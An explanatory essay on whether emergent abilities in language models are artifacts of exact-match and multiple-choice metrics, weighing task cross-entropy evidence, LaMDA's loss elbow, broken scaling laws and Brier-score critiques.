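# Capability jumps that persist under continuous metrics and in the loss itself

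## What is the metric-artifact argument, and what would count against it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". During pretraining, the long first phase of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of general text. Researchers measure success by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 scores 0 and a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69. The pretraining loss is the cross-entropy averaged over general text. Researchers can also compute cross-entropy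 over the correct answers to a single task, and much of the dispute below depends on the difference between these two averages.

Pretraining loss falls very regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

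Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from trained models. The last term, e, is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

Performance on particular tasks is less orderly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities it calls emergent, defining an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, this means that smaller models score at or near chance and larger ones score clearly above it. The paper's best-known example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. On this test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until they reach 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA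 models until they reach 68 billion.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the jumps in capability were partly due to scoring. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so it could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this idea into a quantitative argument and tested it.

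### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from a model family whose cross-entropy per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so that probability is p = exp(−L). Nothing sudden has happened yet, since p creeps up towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the answer is n tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself n times:

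exact match ≈ p^n = exp(−nL)

For a ten-token answer the numbers come out as follows.

| Probability of each correct token | Cross-entropy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Ten-token exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

The second model is much better at the task than the first, but its exact-match score is still near zero. Between the second and third models, exact match rises from 3 to 35 percent. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the ability first appeared in the third model. The column of wrong tokens shows steady improvement across all three. It approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to repair the answer.

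Multiplying the answer length L by n has the same effect as multiplying c by n^(1/|α|), so on a logarithmic size axis a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) contains the same result, that the scale at which success becomes visible grows as a power of the answer's length. Success on long answers looks emergent because more of the available models fall on the flat left tail of the curve.

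The argument needs a separate mechanism for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is often a single token. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other and 0 otherwise. With four options, the probability of the correct one can rise from 10 to 24 percent while the score stays at 0, and a slight further increase can then bring the score to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues propose the Brier score as a remedy. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the true outcome. Whether it is a fair test of multiple-choice tasks is in dispute. Even with a threshold on each question, average accuracy rises suddenly only if many questions cross it at about the same model size. If easy questions cross at small scale and hard ones at large scale, the average climbs gradually.

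Limited data can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. A test of 200 questions cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.001 from zero, so weak models appear to have no ability when they have a little. And if a model family has few large models, the results show the start and end of the rise but not the middle.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the arithmetic that GPT-3 was known for. They asked the four models they could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar sudden rise on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored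 above chance under exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, consistent with p^n.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find this less conclusive than it sounds. They argue that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because for 4237 + 5487 = 9724 the answer 2724 is only one edit away but 7,000 off. They also point out that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10 to 100 percent look modest. The second objection seems to me only half right. A logarithmic axis shows whether the weak models lie on the curve that the argument predicts, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know. But accuracy still rises steeply, and the match between curve and data is judged by eye, without error bounds.

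The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. For each combination of task, metric and model family, the authors computed an "emergence score", which is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the square root of the median squared difference between models adjacent in size. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate set of hand-labelled cases, only 4 metrics did, and multiple-choice grade and exact string match together accounted for more than 92 percent of the claims of emergence. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, replacing multiple-choice grade with the Brier score removed the sudden rises. Berti and colleagues count three tasks on which this happened.

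The 92 percent figure should be compared with how often each metric is used, because a metric that scores most of a benchmark's tasks will account for the most emergent cases even if metrics have nothing to do with emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues answer in part that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, so emergence could have appeared under the others too. Berti and colleagues object that the analysis counts only emergence scores above 100, which excludes results that most people would call a jump. For example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 8.5.

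The third test was in computer vision, where the authors knew of no reports of abrupt abilities, and they tried to produce some through the choice of metric. They trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) on the CIFAR100 photographs. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the authors instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect from transformers classifying handwritten characters, and from convolutional networks classifying digits, by giving credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly. These results show that the choice of metric is sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

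### What the authors claim

The paper claims less than its title suggests. Its limitations section states that the paper does not show "that large language models cannot display emergent abilities", only that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages. The paper also allows that some abilities may arrive abruptly while others only seem to. It concedes that the independence assumption behind p^n is false but defends it as a good enough approximation.

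Earlier versions of the claim were stronger. The May 2023 preprint says that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics", whereas the corresponding sentence in the final version says that the choice of metrics can explain the observation. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that forecast, because they analyze a few tasks, mostly after the fact, and do not predict a larger model's exact-match score from smaller models alone.

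### Evidence that would count against it

Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that a real emergent ability should show up under all reasonable metrics, but it is hard to decide which metrics are reasonable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* observed that any smooth curve can be rescaled to look straight, and any straight one to look sharp. If people can choose the vertical scale freely, each side can make the curve support its view.

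Cross-entropy on the task's own answers is the natural test of the metric-artifact argument, whose premise is that this quantity falls smoothly. The evidence cited for the premise is the scaling law for test loss, but that loss is averaged over enormous numbers of tokens and can fall smoothly even when the loss on three-digit addition does not. A sudden fall or a sharp change of slope in the task's own cross-entropy would therefore contradict the premise, and the use of exact match could not explain it.

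A rise can also be too steep for the metric-artifact argument to explain. Under the toy model, exact match goes from 10 to 90 percent when L falls by a factor of about 22, whatever the length of the answer. If L falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in parameters (α = −0.5), that rise requires a model about 480 times larger. If a model family made the same rise with only a tenfold increase in parameters, it would need another explanation, unless measurements showed that its task loss fell much faster than assumed.

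Some common replies don't count against the metric-artifact argument. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, says that exact match is what we care about, because a model asked for 15 + 23 should answer 38 and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. That is a good reason to keep reporting exact match and to treat its rise as important, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the models. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* offers a helpful comparison with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with practice while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and both are facts about the athlete.

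Wei and colleagues raise a more damaging objection about multi-step reasoning tasks. All-or-nothing scoring may explain why final answers improve suddenly, but it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps rose above chance when they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that, before claiming emergence, researchers not only change the metric but also separate the questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible rise.

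### Jumps, bends and accelerations

People on both sides use "discontinuity" to mean different things. A jump is a large change in a score between neighbouring points on the horizontal axis. A bend is a sharp change in a curve's slope without a gap in its value, as when loss falls slowly up to some size and then steeply. An acceleration is improvement that speeds up with scale relative to the scaling law expected for the task. On a log-log plot, a power law without a constant term is a straight line, and an acceleration appears as a curve that falls ever more steeply.

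These differ in how well they survive a change of metric. A true gap in a curve remains under any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of the score, and a true corner remains under any smooth rescaling that does not flatten the curve at that point. Steepness can change under either kind of rescaling. Exact match makes the curve steeper, but it cannot add a gap or corner to a smooth loss curve, because exp(−nL) is a smooth function of L. An S-shaped accuracy curve does not amount to an acceleration in the sense used here, since the toy model produces one from a power law with a constant exponent.

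Real data consist of separate points, so a gap or a corner in the curve has to be inferred. That inference depends on how close together the points are and on which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

### What the horizontal axis counts

Model size is the number of parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, roughly 6 × N × D for these transformer networks, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Wei and colleagues explain that the two usually give similar pictures because most model families increase both together. But they can diverge. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its older model Gopher and used similar compute. Neither number measures the quality of the training data or the design of the network. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats chance, while GPT-3 with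 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion do not.

Plotting an ability against pretraining loss ranks models by how well they predict general text, regardless of how they were trained. It can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. If loss falls by 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, an ability that takes a tenfold increase to develop will appear within a narrow band of loss, so its gradual rise on a plot against compute will look like a sudden jump on a plot against loss.

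Training step is a different kind of axis because it follows one model through training, using checkpoints saved along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues stress this difference when they separate emergent abilities from grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only much later. A sudden change during training need not produce a jump across model sizes, because every model in a family may go through the same change before training ends, the larger ones sooner. Nor does a jump across model sizes imply a sudden change during training, because comparing finished models doesn't show how quickly each one acquired its abilities.

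### Few models, wide gaps

Wide gaps between model sizes can make a smooth curve look like a jump. In the arithmetic test, the largest of the four GPT-3 models is 26 times the size of the second largest, and PaLM's three sizes are about a factor of 8 apart. In the toy model with α = −0.5, whose curve is smooth, the largest possible change in exact match between neighbouring models is 13 percentage points when their sizes differ by a factor of 2, 37 points at a factor of 8, and 54 points at a factor of 26.

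The same arithmetic can be applied to an actual jump. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. In the toy model, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals nL, so the ratio between two such values gives the fall in loss even if n is unknown. If loss follows a power law in model size, the exponent is about −0.8 between the first two models and about −0.9 between the last two. A score of 1 percent is rough enough that a single power law fits all three points, but a sudden break somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters would fit too, because there is no model in that range to check. If the toy model holds, the scores imply that loss on these answers falls almost in inverse proportion to model size.

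Wei grants that a dense enough series of models would probably show a continuous rise, but he replies that nobody trains such a series and that extending the flat part of the curve would still give the wrong forecast. This reply shifts the argument from sharpness to predictability, which Schaeffer and colleagues list as a separate property of emergent abilities. The two often go together, but a steep rise is predictable if one knows where it will occur, and a gradual curve can still change slope at a point nobody predicted.

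Ruan and colleagues provide a case of the first sort. They gathered 77 openly available models from 21 families, which fills in many of the gaps, and tested four BIG-Bench tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Accuracy followed smooth but steep S-curves. Curves fitted to weaker models, some of them barely above chance, often predicted where stronger models would improve sharply. These predictions were based on a combination of scores on other benchmarks. Predictions based on training compute were much worse, which the researchers attribute to differences in how efficiently model families use compute. So these abilities could be predicted from other abilities, which is a weaker result than predicting them from a training budget.

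The metric-artifact argument does not by itself make abrupt improvements predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine, for *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that it gives no way to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. If an answer's length n is known, we can in principle predict exact-match accuracy by extrapolating the task's cross-entropy, converting it to a per-token probability p, and computing p^n. This works only if small models' losses on the task can be measured well enough (repeated sampling helps where exact match is near zero) and if the loss follows the same curve beyond the largest model tested. For a long chain of reasoning, even n is unclear, since we may not know how to divide the task into steps until some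 model has solved it.

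## Does cross-entropy on a single task ever bend sharply as models grow?

The best-known measurement is in an appendix to the paper that catalogued emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models show an emergent ability and plotted cross-entropy on the correct answers next to the usual score. On three of the tasks, the model classifies or picks from given answers. On the other three, it writes the answer itself: modified arithmetic, the paper's well-known test of sums and products; IPA transliteration, which starts from text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds; and word unscrambling, which asks for a word given its shuffled letters.

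### The elbow in the LaMDA curves

The error rate is one minus the exact-match score for arithmetic and unscrambling, and one minus BLEU for transliteration. BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in a reference answer. According to Wei and colleagues, if cross-entropy stayed flat wherever the error rate did, that would mean the smaller models were getting no better at the task, while if it fell, that would mean they were improving in a way the error rate did not show.

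All six tasks gave the second result. On the three generative tasks, the error rate stayed near 100 percent up to about 10^22 training operations, or 27 billion parameters, while cross-entropy fell, as the metric-artifact argument predicts.

The appendix also contains a result that is hard for the critics to explain. At the scale where the error rate starts to drop, cross-entropy begins to improve faster, which Wei and colleagues call an "elbow". A power law never steepens like that on a plot with one or both axes logarithmic. Exact match can't be the cause either, because it isn't used to calculate cross-entropy.

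In his 2023 reply to critics, Wei discussed two of these curves, but not the one for word unscrambling. He called cross-entropy on modified arithmetic "slightly smoother" than the error rate. On IPA transliteration, he saw a large kink that breaks the trend and would have been hard to predict. These descriptions come from reading a plot by eye, without fitted slopes or error bars, so they can't be much more precise than "mild" or "large".

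How much the early fall in cross-entropy supports the critics depends on what the smaller models were learning. Suppose the task is a sum with a three-digit answer. A model that knows only that the answer has three digits, and spreads its probability evenly over the 900 candidates, has a cross-entropy of 6.8 on the whole answer and is right about once in 900 tries. Its loss is well below that of a model that doesn't yet expect a number, but it cannot add. To get below 6.8, it must learn something about the sum itself, such as the answer's first digit, which would bring the loss down to 4.6. So a gentle fall followed by a steeper one could come from learning the form of the answer first and the arithmetic later. The task's average cross-entropy doesn't separate the two, and early progress on the form would tell us little about when progress on the arithmetic will begin.

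### Partial credit and the BIG-Bench result

Wei and colleagues also rescored three emergent generative tasks with all the metrics BIG-Bench provides for them. Besides BLEU, these include ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how close the output is in meaning to the reference. The sharp rise appeared under every metric, so the researchers concluded that the use of exact match is "not a complete explanation" of emergence on generative tasks.

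I find this check weaker than it looks. BLEU and ROUGE give credit word by word, so they can't give partial credit for a one-word answer, and Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling for that reason. The answer to a sum is also a single word, so if the right answer is 9724, then 2724 earns no more from BLEU than a random string does. Berti and colleagues list arithmetic and IPA transliteration among the rescored tasks (they list four tasks where Wei and colleagues count three, and one of the four, on the periodic table, is one that Wei and colleagues elsewhere class as improving smoothly). Transliteration is the better case because a model can earn credit for some words and not others, though each word must still be entirely right. All these metrics are also computed from the model's output text, not the probabilities behind it, so none of them is continuous in the sense that cross-entropy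 is.

According to Wei, however, the BIG-Bench paper plotted the log-probability of the correct answers and found that it improves smoothly with scale. Wei and colleagues used the same experimental set-up and wrote that their own cross-entropy analysis affirms the BIG-Bench conclusions. This is compatible with the earlier finding if "smoothly" means that the models keep improving even while accuracy is flat, since a curve can do that and still change slope. The LaMDA plots rule out total stagnation followed by a jump, but they don't rule out a bend.

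Later summaries tend to report only half of the evidence. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog, Wei and Tay (2022) wrote that no model improved smoothly on their example tasks, including arithmetic. They did not mention cross-entropy. Berti and colleagues write that the same research shows loss generally improving smoothly, except on the partial-credit tasks, but they leave out the elbow.

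### More parameters and more data at once

There is another possible cause of the elbow, which Wei and colleagues do not discuss. It is an inference from the table of models in their own appendix. Google trained 13 LaMDA models, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and the amount of training data did not stay constant. These are the six largest:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Compute relative to the model above |
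|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion | 137 billion | 65 | 1.7 × 10^21 | |
| 3.6 billion | 136 billion | 38 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 8.6 billion | 132 billion | 15 | 6.8 × 10^21 | 2.3 |
| 29 billion | 132 billion | 4.6 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 69 billion | 292 billion | 4.2 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.2 |
| 137 billion | 674 billion | 4.9 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4.6 |

Up to the 29-billion model (presumably the one that the text gives as 27 billion), Google added parameters but no data. The smallest LaMDA models were trained on about twice as many tokens as the 29-billion one. The data then more than doubled at each of the next two steps, which are also where the error rate falls and cross-entropy bends.

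The scaling law for pretraining loss suggests how much this could matter. Its data term is b/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. With an illustrative β of 0.3, this term rises by 2 percent between the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which saw 142 billion tokens, and the 29-billion-parameter model. It then falls by 21 percent at the next model size and 22 percent at the one after. If loss on a task follows a similar formula, a plot against model size would bend at 29 billion parameters even though the formula's model-size and data terms are both smooth.

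Plotting the loss against compute, which counts tokens as well as parameters, removes only part of the problem. Google put all the extra compute into size between 8.6 and 29 billion parameters, and after that divided it about equally between size and data. While only size grows, the loss falls at a rate of α·a/N^α per unit of log compute. When both grow equally, the rate is half the sum of α·a/N^α and β·b/D^β. The curve therefore steepens if β·b/D^β is the larger term, which happens when the models have too little data for their size. The models probably did have too little, since LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model had fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose designers argued that earlier models had received too little data, had 19. But the slope would double only if β·b/D^β were three times α·a/N^α. So the change in data could well account for a mild bend like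 the one in arithmetic, but less easily for a large kink like the one in transliteration.

All eight of OpenAI's GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, yet their exact-match scores on arithmetic rose sharply between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The sudden rise in accuracy therefore does not require extra data. These accuracy scores cannot show whether GPT-3's cross-entropy on the same questions bends sharply.

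The small number of models adds to the doubt. Only two LaMDA models lie beyond the elbow, with one model at each size, and the gaps in compute are wider there than just before it. Two points are enough to suggest a steeper slope, but not to distinguish a sharp bend at one scale from a gradual acceleration that began earlier.

### Fitting a bend and foreseeing one

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves of this kind. They borrowed the idea from astrophysics, where researchers often use such curves. With a single break it reads:

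y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is whatever the experimenter scales up, such as parameters, data or training steps, and y is a measure such as error or cross-entropy. The constant a is the floor that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve follows a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, that factor is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), so the curve follows a steeper power law with exponent c₀ + c₁. The break is at d, and f controls how gradual it is; a small f gives a sharp bend. Each further break adds another factor with its own three constants.

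The formula also shows why early data give so little warning. For c₁ = 1, the table gives the distance between the broken curve and the original power law, extended past the break, as a share of that power law's height above the floor.

| Position | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the break point (x = d/2) | 33% lower | 0.01% lower |
| At the break (x = d) | 50% lower | 7% lower |
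| Twice the break point (x = 2d) | 67% lower | 50% lower |

A researcher with models up to half the size at which the break occurs could detect the gradual break. To detect the sharp one, they would need to measure loss to within a hundredth of a percent, and chance differences between training runs are normally much larger than that.

Caballero and colleagues tested this on four-digit addition. They trained a very small, one-layer transformer on sets of 144 to 1,008 examples, averaging more than 1,000 runs with different seeds at each size. The curve breaks at around 415 examples, and they needed data from training sets of at least 720 examples to predict the rest of it accurately. When they simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to about 415. On the same task, they also measured test cross-entropy against the number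 of training steps and fitted a curve with two breaks. So bends do occur in a continuous metric, at least in a small model trained only on addition.

A good fit is weak evidence by itself because, as Caballero and colleagues point out, the formula can follow any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. Their extrapolation results are stronger evidence. On 20 language and translation curves from an existing benchmark, their formula predicted held-out points most accurately in 75 percent of cases, and no rival formula was the most accurate in more than 10 percent. These results have little bearing on emergent abilities, however, because the curves track improvement with more training data rather than model size, and all five of the BIG-Bench tasks are on Wei and colleagues' list of tasks that improve smoothly.

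Scaling curves are harder to fit against model size than against dataset size. Caballero and colleagues report that results vary more between seeds when plotted against the number of parameters. For some GPT-3 tasks, the seven smaller models were enough to predict the largest model's score, but for many others, they write, an accurate forecast would need considerably more than seven. A one-break fit to a LaMDA curve would have to estimate the break's position, its sharpness and the new slope from little more than the last three models.

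Caballero and colleagues also call any curve with at least one break "emergent", a definition that covers every plot in their paper. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes many scaling curves as flat near their starting level before they follow a power law. Because breaks are so common, a bend matters for the debate about emergence only if it is sharp and the change in slope is large.

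A bend is easier to predict when similar models have already gone through it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on some of the 56,143 BIG-Bench results they had collected, then used it to predict the rest from the model family, model size, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. Its predictions explained 94 percent of the variance on emergent tasks and 95 percent on the others, and versions of modified arithmetic were among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included the same rise in other models or with other numbers of worked examples. Some of those other models had similar pretraining. The result is good evidence that the rise in arithmetic scores isn't an accident of one measurement, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast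 the rise from small models alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

### Do bends recur in later studies?

The clearest later evidence comes from models that learn a single task. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten problems with exact solutions, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph searches. They computed the loss only on the answer. At each compute budget, they tried a grid of model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the lowest validation loss. On six of the ten tasks, this loss barely improves over a wide range of budgets and then drops quickly. On four of these, including addition, it stays roughly constant until it falls to near zero. On the other two, multiplication and breadth-first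 search (exploring a graph level by level), it falls gradually and then more steeply.

These are strong bends in cross-entropy itself, over far more trained models than the LaMDA family contains. Naidu and colleagues capped the number of training steps and raised the cap a hundredfold for budgets above 10^15 operations, which could have exaggerated some of the bends. But addition had no cap, and its curve has one of the sharpest drops. The bends also depend on how hard the task is. When the task is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, there is no slow phase for lists of 8 numbers, but one appears as the lists get longer.

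It is less clear that growth in model size causes these bends. Naidu and colleagues also saw them when they fixed model size and varied only the number of training examples, and within single training runs. Each model was trained on each example at most once, so at a fixed model size and batch size, more examples meant a longer run. The bend that appears as examples increase may simply mark the point where runs become long enough to include a sudden drop during training.

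Their results also cast doubt on one reading of a flat loss that Wei and colleagues set out, that the models are truly not improving. The network had begun to build something it needed before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, and could detect some of the carry bits in binary addition while the loss was still flat. In a model that had mastered 16-bit addition, erasing the carry information raised the loss from below 10^−9 to 0.03, whereas erasing a random direction made almost no difference.

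For general-purpose language models, the evidence is much thinner. No published study seems to have tracked cross-entropy on the classic emergent tasks across closely spaced model sizes up to the scale of LaMDA's elbow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) comes closest, with models from 14 million to 600 million parameters. It scores individual tasks in bits per byte, which is cross-entropy in base 2 divided by the length of the text in bytes. On every task, the results fall on a single curve that always improves as validation loss does. But the horizontal axis is loss instead of size, the largest model is almost fifty times smaller than LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model, and a curve that always improves can still bend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also finds one curve per task across model sizes, but the shapes differ widely between tasks and don't always rise steadily.

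Other recent research supports the critics' preference for continuous metrics but doesn't rule out bends. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which bits per byte was often a more reliable guide than accuracy on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. The other 61 percent can't be counted as bends in the loss, because the study looked at task performance rather than the task's own cross-entropy. But it also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so results from one model family and one set of prompts may not generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites several studies that observed sharp transitions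 in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples, but these occurred during single training runs, not between models of different sizes.

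## Which smooth score is a fair test of a multiple-choice task?

On the three LaMDA tasks where the model chooses from given answers, cross-entropy on the correct answer is harder to interpret. These tasks test whether the model prefers the right option to the others, but a model can raise the probability of all the options together without preferring the right one any more than before. Continuous metrics differ in how they treat the wrong options, so one can show improvement where another shows none.

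Four of them matter for this dispute:

- The log-probability of the correct option is its cross-entropy with the sign reversed. It ignores the wrong options.
- The normalised probability is the correct option's probability divided by the total probability of all the options.
- The margin is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the wrong ones, for which researchers use either the average or the strongest wrong option.
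- The Brier score, when there are more than two options, adds up the squared errors of the normalised probabilities, with a target of 1 for the right option and 0 for each wrong one. Lower is better.

Here are invented results for four models on one four-option question. The remaining probability goes to words that aren't options.

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Log-probability | Normalised probability | Margin over strongest wrong option | Brier score |
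|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.20 | −0.7 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | −2.3 | 0.20 | −0.7 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36, 0.18, 0.18 | −1.7 | 0.20 | −0.7 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

The probability of the right option rises eighteenfold between models 1 and 3, but all three models give the same wrong option twice the probability of the right one. The rise comes from the models increasingly predicting that the next word will be one of the options. The log-probability of the right option improves with each model, while the other three scores change only with model 4.

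If the options are whole phrases, length matters too, because a longer phrase usually has a lower total log-probability. Researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens to correct for this. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the margin shrank substantially in all three models tested as the number of candidate answers grew from 5 to 160, with or without this correction.

### When right and wrong answers separate

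For these LaMDA tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the average log-probability of the wrong answers. At scales where accuracy was still close to random, this average rose along with the average for the correct answers. The two separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range.

The researchers note that the early improvement can occur even when the probabilities are normalised over the options, so learning the answer format does not fully explain it. They attribute it to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model puts 0.99 on one of two options, chosen without regard to the question. The right option gets 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, so its average log-probability is −2.3, as is the wrong option's. A larger model that gives each option 0.5 scores −0.7 on both. Its cross-entropy is 1.6 lower, although neither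 model identifies the right option better than chance.

The late separation is evidence against the metric-artifact argument on these tasks. If the right option had been gaining on the wrong ones all along without this showing in accuracy, the gap between the averages would have been changing well before accuracy rose. But one of the three tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, which gives accuracy a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The separation also occurs at the point where Google began to increase LaMDA's training data as well as its size.

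A late separation also doesn't have to mean that the growth rate changed. Suppose the gap triples from each model to the next, from 0.02 to 0.06, 0.18, 0.54 and 1.62. The growth rate is constant, but on an ordinary vertical axis the first few values look like zero. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 across questions, it takes about 4,400 questions to distinguish 0.06 from zero by two standard errors. A small test would therefore show a flat line followed by a rise whether or not the change was sudden.

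Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found a similar pattern in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Perplexity fell with model size on right and wrong options alike, although they had expected it to rise on the wrong ones, which are generally false. It even fell on text made entirely of random tokens, perhaps because larger models are better at picking up the statistics of their context. Lower perplexity on a statement is therefore poor evidence that a model treats it as true.

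Xia and colleagues also compared six tasks on which accuracy rises suddenly with twelve on which it rises gradually. On the sudden tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity on general text fell below 8, and at that point the perplexities of the right and wrong options began to separate in the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models. On the gradual tasks, they separated only at the very end of the curve, even though accuracy had been rising gradually.

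This second result complicates the argument of Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They rightly object that perplexity on the correct options doesn't measure whether a model can tell them from incorrect ones, and they cite the separation between the two at the end of training as support for emergent abilities. But Xia and colleagues describe the same late separation on tasks where performance improved gradually. Averages may hide an early gap on some questions, so when the averages separate is an unreliable guide to when the ability began.

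Xia and colleagues side with the critics of emergence. When they followed the six tasks through training, instead of comparing finished models, accuracy grew smoothly. They were still using a thresholded metric, so the growth looked smoother because they had more checkpoints, not because they had changed the metric. The curves for individual tasks also fluctuated a good deal, which would make a small jump or bend hard to see.

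### What a falling Brier score can hide

Schaeffer and colleagues' main evidence on multiple-choice tasks is that LaMDA's sudden rises disappear under the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that a model can lower (improve) its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. They imagine a four-option test on which each letter is right equally often. A model that ignores the questions and always answers A with certainty scores 0 on a quarter of them and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that also ignores the questions but gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on each one, half the first model's average.

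Expanding the squares shows where the improvement comes from. If p_c is the normalised probability of the correct option, then for k options:

Brier score = 1 − 2p_c + (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

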